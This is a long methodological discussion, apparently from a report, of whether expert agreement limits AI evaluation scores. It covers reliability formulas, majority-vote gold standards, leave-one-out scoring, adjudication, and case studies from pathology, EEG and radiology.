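The ceiling depends on what the model had to match. If each test label had been one expert's choice, a perfect system would have scored between 71 and 83 percent. But the paper's description of the dataset makes clear that each label is the majority choice of at least three experts. Let *m* be the share of experts who favor the more popular report in a pair. A perfect system then matches the majority of three with probability:

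3*m*² − 2*m*³

Averaged over all pairs, the ceiling is between about 71 and 92 percent. It is 71 percent if experts are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and 92 percent if 83 percent of experts favor the more popular report in every pair.

A coin toss would score 50 percent. The model has covered almost three quarters of the distance from there to the ceiling if the ceiling is 71 percent, but only a little over a third if it is 92 percent. The share of its errors that no system could have avoided might be anywhere from more than four fifths, with the lower ceiling, to about a quarter, with the higher one.

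Some features of the study suggest a ceiling toward the lower end. The team kept only the two best reports for each question to make the comparisons hard. It also didn't allow ties, so an expert who found two reports equally good still had to pick one. But the test each expert had to pass before starting suggests a higher ceiling. It required them to match the research team's labels on at least 80 percent of 20 practice pairs. If most pairs were toss-ups, an expert would match only about 71 percent on average, and many would have failed. However, the practice pairs may have been easier than the real ones.

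Agreement also varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. The possible ceiling therefore runs from about 75 to 94 percent for law and from about 67 to 89 percent for the arts. (The paper's figures also don't quite fit together. It reports that 57.8 percent of pairs were unanimous, which with exactly three votes each would mean 71.9 percent agreement rather than 71.4. The difference is too small to matter here.)

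The team could narrow the range by collecting two more votes on each of a few hundred pairs. About 20 percent of those pairs should split 3–2 if disagreement comes from slips, compared with about 36 percent if it comes from toss-ups.

### Ceilings for numerical ratings

When experts give scores on a scale and evaluators correlate the system's scores with the experts' average, agreement between experts gives a single estimate of the ceiling instead of a range.

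The standard model treats each rating as a true score plus a random error. "True" has a modest meaning here. It is the average score that the item would get from all suitable raters, whether or not they are right. The reliability of a single rater, *r*, is the share of the variation in her ratings that comes from true scores, and if raters are interchangeable it equals the correlation between any two of them. Averaging the ratings of *k* raters divides the variance of the error by *k*. The reliability of the average is then:

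*R* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It gives the correlation you would expect between the average scores of two separate panels, each with *k* raters. A perfect system, which knows every item's true score, would have a higher correlation with a panel's average:

ceiling = √*R*

The square root appears for the same reason that a perfect system matches an expert more often than another expert does. A perfect system has no random error, so comparing it with a panel involves only the panel's error, whereas comparing two panels involves the error of both.

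*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) applies this to programs that grade essays. Researchers usually judge these programs by kappa with quadratic weights, which is close to a correlation when the program's scores have the same average and spread as the human ones. In a collection of essays by English learners, each graded by two people from a pool of 26, the two graders' kappa averaged 0.50. The formula gives *R* = 2 × 0.50 / 1.50, or 0.67, and a ceiling of 0.82. In simulations with known true scores, the estimated ceiling was within about 0.01 of what a perfect system achieved.

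He also calculates that a program with random errors as large as a single human grader's would have an expected correlation of √(*rR*) with the panel's average, or 0.58 for these essays. A program no better than one human grader could therefore correlate more strongly with the panel's average than the graders do with each other.

The publisher could get rid of its range in the same way, by asking for a different kind of answer. It could have the system predict the share of experts who would say yes, then correlate those predictions with the average of the three experts' votes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. One expert's reliability is 0.49, so *R* is 0.74 and the ceiling is 0.86. The ceiling is the same whether the experts slip or half the summaries are toss-ups, because the system can predict a toss-up perfectly by answering "half," which it can't do when it must answer yes or no.

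Spearman–Brown assumes that each item has the same number of ratings and that raters are equally noisy on all items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. His measure, also called rho-Perfect, estimates the same ceiling from the individual ratings:

rho-Perfect = √[(*V* − *noise*) / *V*]

*V* is the variance of the items' average ratings. To get the noise, you divide the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings that item received, then average over all items. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

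Nobody can observe a perfect system, so he tested the measure indirectly. If it is right, its square should equal the correlation between two similar panels. He took four collections of ratings (two of speech recordings, one of movies and one of music), split each item's ratings into two halves, and compared the prediction with the actual correlation:

| Ratings | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
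|---|---|---|
| Speech (BVCC) | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Movies (MovieLens) | 0.710 | 0.701 |
| Speech (SOMOS) | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Music (MERP) | 0.478 | 0.502 |

The fit is good, though somewhat worse for SOMOS when he split the raters into two groups instead (0.258 predicted, 0.297 actual). SOMOS also shows how misleading agreement can be as a ceiling. The two half-panels correlated at only 0.28, but a perfect system would correlate at 0.53 with either.

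However, splitting a panel can't reveal errors that all its members share. Uto warns that if raters are biased in the same direction, even a system that scored every essay at its real quality would fall short of √*R*. A system could avoid this shortfall by learning to copy the bias.

A ceiling can help evaluators interpret a low score. Cumlin looked at a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with the average human ratings was 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, against a ceiling of 0.70. The lower ceiling shows that noisy ratings explain some of the drop, but better ratings alone would not close the remaining gap of 0.31 between the program's correlation and the ceiling.

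*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) derives essentially the same formula in a different way. It calculates ceilings for 18 tests in which people rated speech, images or video from 1 to 5. The ceilings ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The lowest was for a speech test with an average of 3.5 votes per recording, and the highest were for tests with more than 20 votes per item. In the speech test, the variance of the votes on a recording averaged 0.93, so the noise was 0.93 / 3.5, or about 0.26. The variance of the average ratings was 0.99, which makes the ceiling √[(0.99 − 0.26) / 0.99], or 0.86.

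Their method also works when researchers have published only the average ratings. It then estimates the missing variance from other tests on the same scale or from a simple model of how people vote. In the 18 tests, the ceilings from the voting model were off by at most about 0.02.

Pieper and Voran warn that the ceiling is an expected value, so a system can occasionally beat it by luck, though not consistently. They also warn that it doesn't apply to data the system was trained on, since the system can memorize the random errors in those ratings.

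### A test with 80 raters

Most panels are too small to check these formulas against a nearly noise-free average. One exception is a set of 140 short recordings of people speaking English, nearly all of them learners. About 80 trained raters scored every speaker from 0 to 10. Uehara (2026) analyzed the fluency scores in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*. The average correlation between pairs of raters was just 0.39.

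With *r* = 0.393, the formulas give:

| Raters in the panel | Reliability of their average (*R*) | One outside rater's expected correlation with it | Ceiling (√*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Agreement between raters is the same in every row, but the ceiling rises from 0.63 to 0.99 as the panel grows. Even for a panel of one, 0.39 is far too low a ceiling.

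The predicted correlation between a single rater and the consensus, 0.62 in the table, closely matches the average of 0.621 that Uehara found. He also calculated the figure from a slightly different estimate of one rater's reliability, 0.371, and got 0.60. The formulas are for ordinary correlations and his are rank correlations, but here the two are almost the same. Including a rater's own score in the consensus makes little difference with 80 raters, though it would matter a great deal with three.

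His scoring system combines a language model's judgment of the transcript with five measurements, mostly of the speaker's timing, such as how much of the recording is silence. He didn't fit the system to the human scores. On the 130 learners' recordings with usable audio, its correlation with the consensus was 0.818, more than twice the correlation between two raters. The margin of error is about 0.06, so the system is well below the ceiling of 0.99.

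How the system compares with a human depends on which human you choose. The mean of 0.62 is a rather low standard, because some raters agreed very poorly with everyone else and pulled it down. The median rater had a correlation of 0.73 with the consensus, and the best had 0.88. The system did better than 81 percent of the raters, which is impressive, but about 15 of the 80 did better still. The "single-human ceiling" in the paper's title is the raters' mean score, which many of them also beat.

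## Have systems scored above expert agreement?

Systems have scored above expert agreement many times. Boguslav and Cohen found counterexamples to the strict claim in 2017, and newer systems have provided more. However, a system can agree with experts more than they agree with one another and still be less accurate than the experts.

### Twenty counterexamples

Boguslav and Cohen first looked for the source of the claim. They found six publications that state it outright, some by leading researchers, but none cited evidence for it. A professional literature-search service couldn't find a source either. They then looked for counterexamples, narrowing around 100 papers to six, which described 20 systems that had scored above the annotators' agreement. The tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court.

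| | Median agreement | Median system score | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems above agreement | 0.75 | 0.84 | +0.08 |
| Systems below agreement | 0.76 | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| All systems | 0.75 | 0.64 | −0.14 |

Median agreement is almost the same in both groups, so the winning systems did not win merely because their annotators were unusually inconsistent. The table can't show how often systems win, because Boguslav and Cohen kept only papers in which at least one system did.

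Some of the 20 comparisons are shaky. Researchers usually compared a system's F1 score with an agreement figure, which was often a kappa. Boguslav and Cohen defend this comparison for tasks such as marking phrases in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero, but chance agreement is much higher when the only answers are "lie" and "truth." One paper used precision alone, which a system can raise by flagging only the obvious cases. The most convincing examples come from a 2015 competition on clinical notes, where a few systems scored above both the annotators' agreement with each other and their agreement with the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

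Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the 20 results are not just noise, because the systems' scores rise with agreement (a rank correlation of 0.81). This argument is weak, since selecting only results in which the system scored above agreement creates a correlation by itself. When annotators agree 90 percent of the time, for example, only systems that score above 90 percent are included. If agreement and scores were unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping only the pairs with the higher score would still produce a rank correlation of about 0.47.

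The paper had little influence at first. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) report in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that it had seven citations by March 2022, and they list many later papers and lectures that repeat the claim that agreement is a ceiling. They think this claim may have wasted money. In 2015, for example, another team collected a new set of word-similarity ratings, partly because programs had reached the supposed ceiling on the older sets. If that wasn't a ceiling, the older ratings could still have helped researchers improve their programs.

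### A simulation with two annotators

Richie and colleagues tested the claim in a simulation simple enough to show exactly what is going on. Each item is a single number, *x*, drawn from a bell curve centered on 0. An annotator says yes to it with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The annotator says yes 50 percent of the time when *x* is 0 and 88 percent of the time when *x* is 2. Two such annotators independently label the same 100 test items, and each labels a separate 500 items for training. A simple statistical model learns from the 1,000 training labels, then gives each test item the label it calculates to be more likely. The researchers average the model's scores against the two annotators and compare the result with the annotators' score against each other.

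Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 with the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 with each other was 0.58. On kappa, the model got about 0.35 and the annotators 0.16. According to the formulas for a perfect system, two of these annotators should agree on about 59 percent of items, and a perfect system should match either one on about 67 percent. The model therefore did nearly as well as a perfect system would, even though the annotators agreed little with each other.

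Both annotators follow the same rule, so the simulation also describes one person labeling the test items twice. A person's agreement with herself therefore isn't a ceiling either.

Few researchers would accept labels with a kappa of 0.16, so the second experiment made the annotators more realistic. One annotator now leaned toward yes, and the other leaned equally toward no. Both could also be more consistent, giving the same answer nearly every time they saw the same item, and could use a second piece of information that the model never saw. Richie and colleagues tried three settings for each of these features, in every combination. They ran each combination once with a model that always gave the more likely answer and once with a model as inconsistent as the annotators.

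The model scored above the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 conditions, including the one the researchers consider realistic. In that condition, the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked a little of the information they had.

In all eight conditions where the model lost, it lacked some of the annotators' information. In seven, it also answered erratically. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent and had identical thresholds, and the information the model lacked influenced them half as much as the information it had. The model could therefore gain little by averaging out their noise and nothing by using a threshold between theirs.

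You can't infer from the 46 wins how often real systems would win, because Richie and colleagues chose how much information to hide so that the model would sometimes win and sometimes lose. Hiding more would have produced more losses.

### Why disagreement helps the system

A model trained on many labels averages out random variation in them. If an expert flags a sound summary because she is tired, the model can't predict her mistake from the summary, so it mostly learns how experts usually respond to similar summaries.

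Differences in standards also help a system score above expert agreement. In the simulation, the model's advantage grew as the annotators' thresholds moved further apart. Suppose again that in all 510 disagreements between two of the publisher's experts, the first says yes and the second says no, because the second has a stricter standard for what counts as serious. A system with a standard halfway between theirs would flag 255 of the 510. It would match each expert on 1,745 summaries, or 87 percent, while the experts match each other on only 74.5 percent. But if the publisher wants the first expert's standard, the system is still worse than she is.

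The agreement figure is also easy to beat for a more general reason. When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, any answer the system gives matches exactly one of them. The publisher's system would therefore average 255 matches per expert on the 510 disputed summaries, where the experts never match each other. To fall to the experts' level of agreement with each other, it would have to contradict both of them on 255 of the 1,490 summaries where they agree, or about 17 percent.

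The system's average score would also be the same whether it sided with the correct expert or the mistaken one in every dispute. A system can therefore beat the agreement figure by doing reasonably well on the undisputed summaries, even if it does terribly on the disputed ones.

With a third expert, it does matter which side the system takes, because siding with the majority matches two people instead of one. In a study by Nakamura and colleagues, when two of the three human coders disagreed about a text, the third coder's label decided the majority. The 13 language models tested matched that label about 65 percent of the time on average.

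Programs can also learn from inconsistent labels made by real annotators. In *Relation between Agreement Measures on Human Labeling and Machine Learning Performance* (2008), Passonneau, Lippincott and colleagues had seven people sort passages from art-history texts by the kind of information they contained, then trained and tested programs on different annotators' labels. The programs often performed quite well even though agreement between annotators was below the recommended level. They also did no better when trained on the better annotators' labels.

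However, averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every annotator makes about the same kind of passage. Such a mistake is a pattern, so the model will learn it.

### Recent cases

One of the clearest recent examples comes from pathology, in a study that used the same measure for people and AI systems. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, Lomans, Angerilli and colleagues (2025) asked five pathologists to mark every tumor cell in 19 images of stomach tissue and assign each cell to one of three types. The pathologists' average agreement with one another, measured by F1, was 0.42. An AI system called nnU-Net averaged 0.49 with the pathologists, and a second system scored 0.41.

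Nearly all of nnU-Net's advantage over the pathologists came from telling cell types apart. On the type the pathologists disagreed about most, it scored 0.32 and they scored 0.23. On identifying tumor cells regardless of type, it scored 0.75 and they scored 0.74. This is what you would expect if the system's classifications fell between those of pathologists who set different boundaries between the types.

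Two of the five pathologists had also reviewed and corrected the system's training labels, which may have raised its agreement with them. The team reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but its test treats scores that share an image or a pathologist as independent, so the true p-value is probably higher.

Other studies report much bigger gaps because they compare the system with an average of many experts. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average scores of 16 experts, while pairs of experts had an average correlation of 0.158. The fair comparison is with how well one more expert would correlate with that same average. If the experts are interchangeable, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an expected correlation of 0.34 for that expert and 0.87 for a perfect judge. The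 AI judge is still well above the typical expert, but the gap is smaller than it is against 0.158.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives the same warning about its own AI judges, which it compared with the average of two experts. It says that even if the judges agreed with that average more than the experts agreed with each other, this would not mean the judges had outperformed the experts. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) is similarly cautious, although its two judges agreed more with individual experts (mean kappas of 0.59 and 0.55) than the experts did with each other (0.48).

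A system can score above expert agreement almost automatically when the experts are accepting or rejecting its labels. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, experts accepted 95.7 percent of the AI pipeline's labels, and this share was reported as their agreement with the pipeline. The experts agreed with each other on 92.6 percent. If each expert had rejected 4.3 percent of the labels at random, two experts would have agreed on only 91.8 percent, because they would rarely have rejected the same ones. The pipeline would therefore score above expert agreement even if the rejections had nothing to do with its mistakes.

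Human agreement can also be so low that exceeding it means little. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a professional annotation team and a non-expert each labeled 90 items using only the abstracts of scientific papers, and the kappa between them was 0.17. Every AI model agreed with the professionals more than the non-expert did, but no model agreed with either of them well enough to count as reliable. Two of the leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so comparing the models only with one another would have made them seem far more trustworthy.

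### Where systems still fall short

Two other studies support the weak claim that systems tend to score low where experts often disagree. Passonneau and colleagues found that programs did better on the categories where the seven annotators agreed more. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models that predict each annotator's own labels instead of a consensus. These models made larger errors on annotators who disagreed more with the others. The number of labels available from an annotator had no clear effect.

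Many systems also score well below expert agreement. In the papers that Boguslav and Cohen collected, the typical system scored 0.14 below the agreement between annotators. Richie and colleagues suggest that older models lacked much of the information annotators used, which would have made expert agreement look like a real limit. They expected systems to exceed expert agreement more often as models improved.

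Even recent models sometimes score well below the level of agreement between people. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) had three people and five language models assign one or more codes to messages. It measured agreement between two coders as the number of codes both chose divided by the number either chose. People averaged 0.52 with each other but only 0.30 with the models. The first figure comes from the 284 messages that more than one person coded and the second from all 2,210, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty. The models' scores with one another were higher than their scores with the people, ranging from 0.37 to 0.68, so they seem to have shared a way of reading the messages that differed from the people's.

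### Proving that a system beats the average expert

Scoring above the agreement figure doesn't show that a system is more accurate than the experts. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021; later presented at ICLR 2023) proposes a test for superhuman accuracy on tasks that have a true label nobody can observe. "Superhuman" here means more accurate than the average annotator, not the best one. The test compares the highest accuracy the average annotator could have with the lowest accuracy the system could have.

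For the annotators, suppose each is right with probability *p*. If one being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, two of them are both right at least *p*² of the time. Whenever both are right they agree, so *p*² can't exceed their agreement rate, and *p* can't exceed its square root. The formal version allows annotators to differ in accuracy:

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

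The average includes each annotator paired with herself, which counts as perfect agreement. For the publisher's three experts, it covers three such pairs and six ordered pairs of different people, so the limit is √[(3 + 6 × 0.745) / 9], or 91 percent. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter limit that leaves out the self-pairs. This limit is √0.745, or 86 percent, but it is guaranteed to hold only if the experts are equally accurate.

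For the system, they use its rate of agreement with the consensus:

system's accuracy ≥ share of items on which it matches the consensus

On yes-or-no questions, a system's score against the expert consensus can't overstate its accuracy if the system is right at least half the time when the consensus is wrong. The system gets undeserved credit for each consensus mistake it repeats and loses deserved credit for each one it avoids, so under that condition it loses at least as much credit as it wrongly gains.

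The publisher's system matches the majority vote on 74.5 percent of summaries. To pass, it would have to match on more than 91 percent, or 86 percent with the tighter limit, plus a margin for sampling error. If the experts disagree because they sometimes make mistakes, a perfect system would match 94 percent and could pass. If half the summaries are toss-ups, with no true label, no system could pass.

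Xu and colleagues applied the test to language models from 2018 to 2020. In a task that involved deciding whether one sentence followed from another, the best model matched the consensus on 91.9 percent of 10,000 sentence pairs. The limit for the average annotator was 90.4 percent, or 87.9 percent in the tighter version. Their reported confidence of more than 99.9 percent that the model was superhuman relies on the tighter limit. The same method gives only about 70 percent with the looser one.

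The test doesn't work if the system shares the majority's mistakes. Suppose the publisher's experts are right whenever they are unanimous, but in 500 of the 765 split votes the lone dissenter is right, perhaps because she knows statistics that the other two don't. A system that always copies the majority would match the gold standard and pass the test, but it would be right on only 1,500 of the 2,000 summaries, or 75 percent, while the experts would average 79 percent.

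Mistakes that the experts share only with one another are less of a problem. They raise the experts' agreement, which raises the limit and makes the test harder to pass.

Xu and colleagues checked their two assumptions on tasks with known answers, in which people and AI models had to say which color or shape was most common in a picture. Both assumptions held. On the shape task, when the people were wrong, the weaker model was right 58 percent of the time and the stronger one 90 percent. But these models had learned from computer-generated pictures, not from people's answers, so they were much less likely to share people's mistakes than a model that learns from experts' labels. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true labels to check the assumptions, but the publisher has no obvious way to get true labels for whether a flaw is serious.

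## What does a majority-vote gold standard do to the comparison?

The publisher has no true labels, so it scores the AI system and its three experts against the experts' majority vote. The system matches that vote on 74.5 percent of summaries, and each expert matches it on 87 percent. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so part of the gap comes from the scoring method rather than from ability.

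### Making a consensus label

Three experts answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, but two experts who disagree have to talk it over, call in someone else or follow a fixed rule. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies in which a panel decided which patients had a disease. Of the 63 studies that gave the panel's size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. One study, with a panel of four, counted the disease as absent whenever the experts disagreed. Only 29 of the 81 studies explained how they handled disagreements.

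Ties are more common when there are more than two possible labels. Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues (2019), in *Dreem Open Datasets*, had five technologists assign each 30-second segment of sleep to one of five stages. The most common label won, and ties went to the label chosen by the technologist who agreed most with the others on that recording. A label can win without a majority under this rule, since five votes can split 2–2–1. According to *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026), all five technologists agreed on only 12 percent of the segments of healthy people's sleep that were finally labeled N1, the lightest stage. Its counts imply that in about 15 percent of N1 segments, no stage got more than two votes.

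Some evaluators drop the difficult items. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), five annotators could answer "uncertain," and the team left out texts where "uncertain" won or no answer did. This can raise scores a lot. If half of the publisher's summaries are toss-ups, a perfect system matches the majority on 74.5 percent of all summaries, but on 90 percent of those where the experts were unanimous. Keeping the difficult items can also distort scores. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, argue from simulations that forcing a panel to say yes or no about patients it is unsure of can bias the measured accuracy of a test.

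### An expert's own vote

All three experts match the majority in the 1,235 unanimous votes. In each of the 765 split votes, two of the three match it, so the average expert matches it in 510. That makes 1,745 matches out of 2,000, or about 87 percent.

This calculation uses only the number of split votes, so it gives 87 percent whether the experts make mistakes or half the summaries are toss-ups. A held-out expert would match the majority on 81 percent of summaries in the first case and 74.5 percent in the second.

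Having a vote makes a person more likely to match the majority, even if they know nothing. If three people toss coins, each of them matches the majority 75 percent of the time, while an outsider matches it 50 percent of the time. The advantage shrinks slowly as the panel grows. With five people tossing coins, each matches the majority 69 percent of the time, and with seven, 66 percent.

If the publisher compares 74.5 percent with 87 percent, it will conclude that its system is well below expert level. If the experts make mistakes, about half of that gap is real. If half the summaries are toss-ups, none of the gap is real, and the publisher would be rejecting a system that no other system could beat.

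### Leaving one expert out

The usual remedy is to remove one expert at a time and score both that expert and the system against the consensus of the others. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) did this with four people who rated the stance of 40 statements, which gave 160 comparisons. The AI system was closer to the consensus in 36, the held-out person was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. The comparisons overlap because each statement appears four times, but the result also holds statement by statement, with the AI ahead on 21, the people ahead on 4, and 15 tied.

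Leaving someone out makes the panel smaller, which is a serious problem if it only had three members. When one of the publisher's experts sits out, the other two disagree on 510 summaries, and the held-out expert's score depends on what the publisher does with those:

| When the other two experts disagree | Held-out expert's score |
|---|---|
| Drop the summary | 82.9% (1,235 of 1,490) |
| Pick one of their answers at random | 74.5% (1,490 of 2,000) |
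| Accept either answer | 87.25% (1,745 of 2,000) |

Picking an answer at random compares the held-out expert with one other expert, so it gives the agreement rate again. Accepting either answer gives the 87 percent again, because on a yes-or-no question the held-out expert must match one of the two. Guillot and colleagues use this second rule when they measure how reliable each technologist is. It distorts the result less there, because with five sleep stages a technologist can still choose a label that no one else chose.

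All three scores are the same under both explanations of the disagreement. The publisher needs a fourth expert, as Zhao and colleagues had in their study of clinical reasoning, to get the 81 or 74.5 percent that would distinguish the two explanations. If the fourth expert settles only the cases where the other two disagree, the labels are the same as those from a majority vote of all three.

The publisher also has to score the system against the same reduced panels as the experts. If a publisher with five experts scored the system against all five but each expert against the other four, the two scores would come from different answer keys.

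### One set of recordings, many answer keys

Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, tried several answer keys on the same data. Electrographic status epilepticus is prolonged or nearly continuous seizure activity that shows up on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and it needs urgent treatment. Five specialists read 604 recordings and two more read 382 of them, all working independently and without clinical information about the patients. The AI system came from Ceribell, which employs several of the study's authors.

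The study reports sensitivity, the share of true cases that a reader catches, and specificity, the share of other recordings that the reader correctly clears. What counts as a true case depends on the panel:

| Answer key | Cases | AI: sensitivity | AI: specificity | Median reviewer: sensitivity | Median reviewer: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all reviewers | 8 | 87.5% | 93.9% | 75% | 99.0% |
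| Majority without the reviewer being scored | 3 to 8 | 100% | 93.5% | 60% | 98.7% |
| Majority of three, scoring only outsiders | 4 to 18 | 71.4% | 93.9% | 50% | 98.4% |

(Where the panel varied, the AI figures are medians too.)

A single reviewer would have been an even less stable standard. The published percentages imply that the strictest reviewer found one case and the most liberal found about 91. Because the AI flagged 43 recordings, its sensitivity could have been at most 47 percent when judged against the most liberal reviewer alone, and would have been either 0 or 100 percent against the strictest.

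Removing a reviewer's own vote lowered the typical reviewer's sensitivity by 15 points, but it also changed which recordings counted as cases. A recording counted only if more than half of the reviewers called it a case. If three of five did and one of those three was left out, the remaining four were tied and the recording no longer counted. One reviewer went from catching six of eight cases to three of five, because that reviewer had flagged all three of the cases that were removed. Leaving out the strictest reviewer removed no cases.

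The AI's sensitivity went up for the same reason. The AI had missed one of the eight cases, and in four of the seven reduced panels that case was no longer on the list. With so few cases, a single recording can change sensitivity by 12.5 to 33 points.

The AI was more sensitive and less specific than the typical reviewer under all three majority rules, so that finding doesn't depend on the choice of panel. But a reader who flags EEGs more readily will catch more cases and also give more false alarms, so the finding doesn't show that the AI reads EEGs better. The reviewer who flagged most readily caught every case, with a specificity of about 86 percent.

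### When an expert sees the other labels

Having a senior expert make the final decision doesn't keep experts' own votes from influencing the gold standard they're judged against if the senior expert has already seen those votes. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (Onur, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026), three anesthesiologists looked at ultrasound images from 115 heart surgery patients and judged whether an injected anesthetic had spread properly in the chest wall. A fourth, with 15 years of experience, looked at the same images and the other three's verdicts, then set the final label.

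The final label matched the majority vote for all 115 patients, including 45 on whom the three anesthesiologists had split. If the senior expert had judged independently, with a 90 percent chance of siding with the majority in each split case, the chance of doing so in all 45 would have been less than 1 percent. Onur and colleagues acknowledge that it's impossible to tell from the labels how the senior expert reached each decision. Because the senior expert's opinion didn't change any label, each anesthesiologist was in effect scored against a majority vote that included their own.

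The numbers are almost the same as the publisher's. On average, the three anesthesiologists matched the final label for 87 percent of patients but matched one another for only 74 percent.

The study also compared the anesthesiologists with five general-purpose AI systems on balanced accuracy. This is the average of the percentage of successful injections that a reader labeled successful and the percentage of the others that the reader labeled unsuccessful. Guessing gives about 50 percent.

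| | Against the final label | Against individual anesthesiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologists | 76.9–91.9% | 57.7–72.4% |
| Best AI system (Kimi K2.6) | 66.9% | 55.4–64.9% |
| Other four AI systems | 44.6–53.5% | 42.3–53.9% |

The best AI system scored 10 points below the weakest anesthesiologist when judged against the final label, but its range overlapped with theirs when judged against individual anesthesiologists. The other four systems did little or no better than guessing on either comparison, so removing the experts' advantage doesn't help them. Onur and colleagues say their study can't establish that the experts were more accurate than the AI.

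### Voting or discussion?

Many panels settle disagreements through discussion, called adjudication. An expert can point out something the others missed, but a confident expert can also talk the others into a mistake. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of research methods, warns about the influence of "strong personalities" in these meetings. Whether the discussion corrects a mistake or spreads one, the panel's members will agree more afterward. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three annotators discussed the cases they disagreed on before settling their labels, so the paper cautions that its agreement figures don't describe independent raters.

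A better test is whether two panels that never talk to each other reach the same answers. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, ran this test on 1,100 chest X-rays. Six radiologists read each image, three from each of two separate groups. Each panel of three then discussed its disagreements online, without knowing who had written which comment, for at least two rounds if necessary. The table shows agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, first between two individuals and then between the two panels:

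| Finding | Two individuals | Panels: majority vote | Panels: yes if anyone says yes | Panels: after two rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

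Majority voting improved agreement on every finding, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from independent slips. The publisher's experts have an alpha of 0.49. If they disagree because of slips, two separate panels of three would have an alpha of 0.77 with each other. If half the summaries are toss-ups, the panels would agree no more than individuals do, and alpha would stay at 0.49. For fractures and enlarged hearts, the radiologists went from 0.51 to about 0.65, roughly halfway between those two outcomes. (The comparison is loose, because the findings were much rarer than the publisher's flaws.)

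Majority voting can go wrong with fractures, which are easy to overlook but hard to deny once someone has pointed them out. If only one radiologist in three spots a fracture, the vote throws out the correct answer. Counting a fracture whenever anyone reported one worked much better, and so did discussion. Discussion also helped with fluid in the lungs, where the radiologists mostly disagreed about how much was enough to report.

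Discussion did not improve agreement on airspace opacity or collapsed lungs, and agreement on nodules fell slightly. One panel had become more likely to hedge about possible nodules, and Duggan and colleagues counted a hedge as a yes. On one image, the two panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions. The researchers had no CT scans to check the answers against, so they could measure whether a method gave reproducible labels but not whether the labels were right.

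### Giving some experts more weight

A majority vote counts every expert equally, even if one is far more accurate than the others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each expert's error rates without knowing the right answers. A common way to start is to use the majority votes as provisional labels. You calculate how often each expert says yes to items labeled yes and to items labeled no, use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is really a yes, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change.

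Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which this overturns a majority. Here it is with summaries. Suppose 20 percent of a batch has a serious flaw, and the experts have these habits:

| | Flags this share of flawed summaries | Flags this share of sound summaries |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 75% | 40% |
| Second expert | 65% | 30% |
| Third expert | 90% | 20% |

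The first two flag a summary and the third doesn't. To compare the two possibilities, multiply the share of such summaries in the batch by the probability of each expert's answer:

flawed: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

sound: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the summary is flawed is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 percent, although two of the three experts flagged it. The probability is low partly because flaws are rare in the batch, but even if half the summaries were flawed, it would be only 34 percent.

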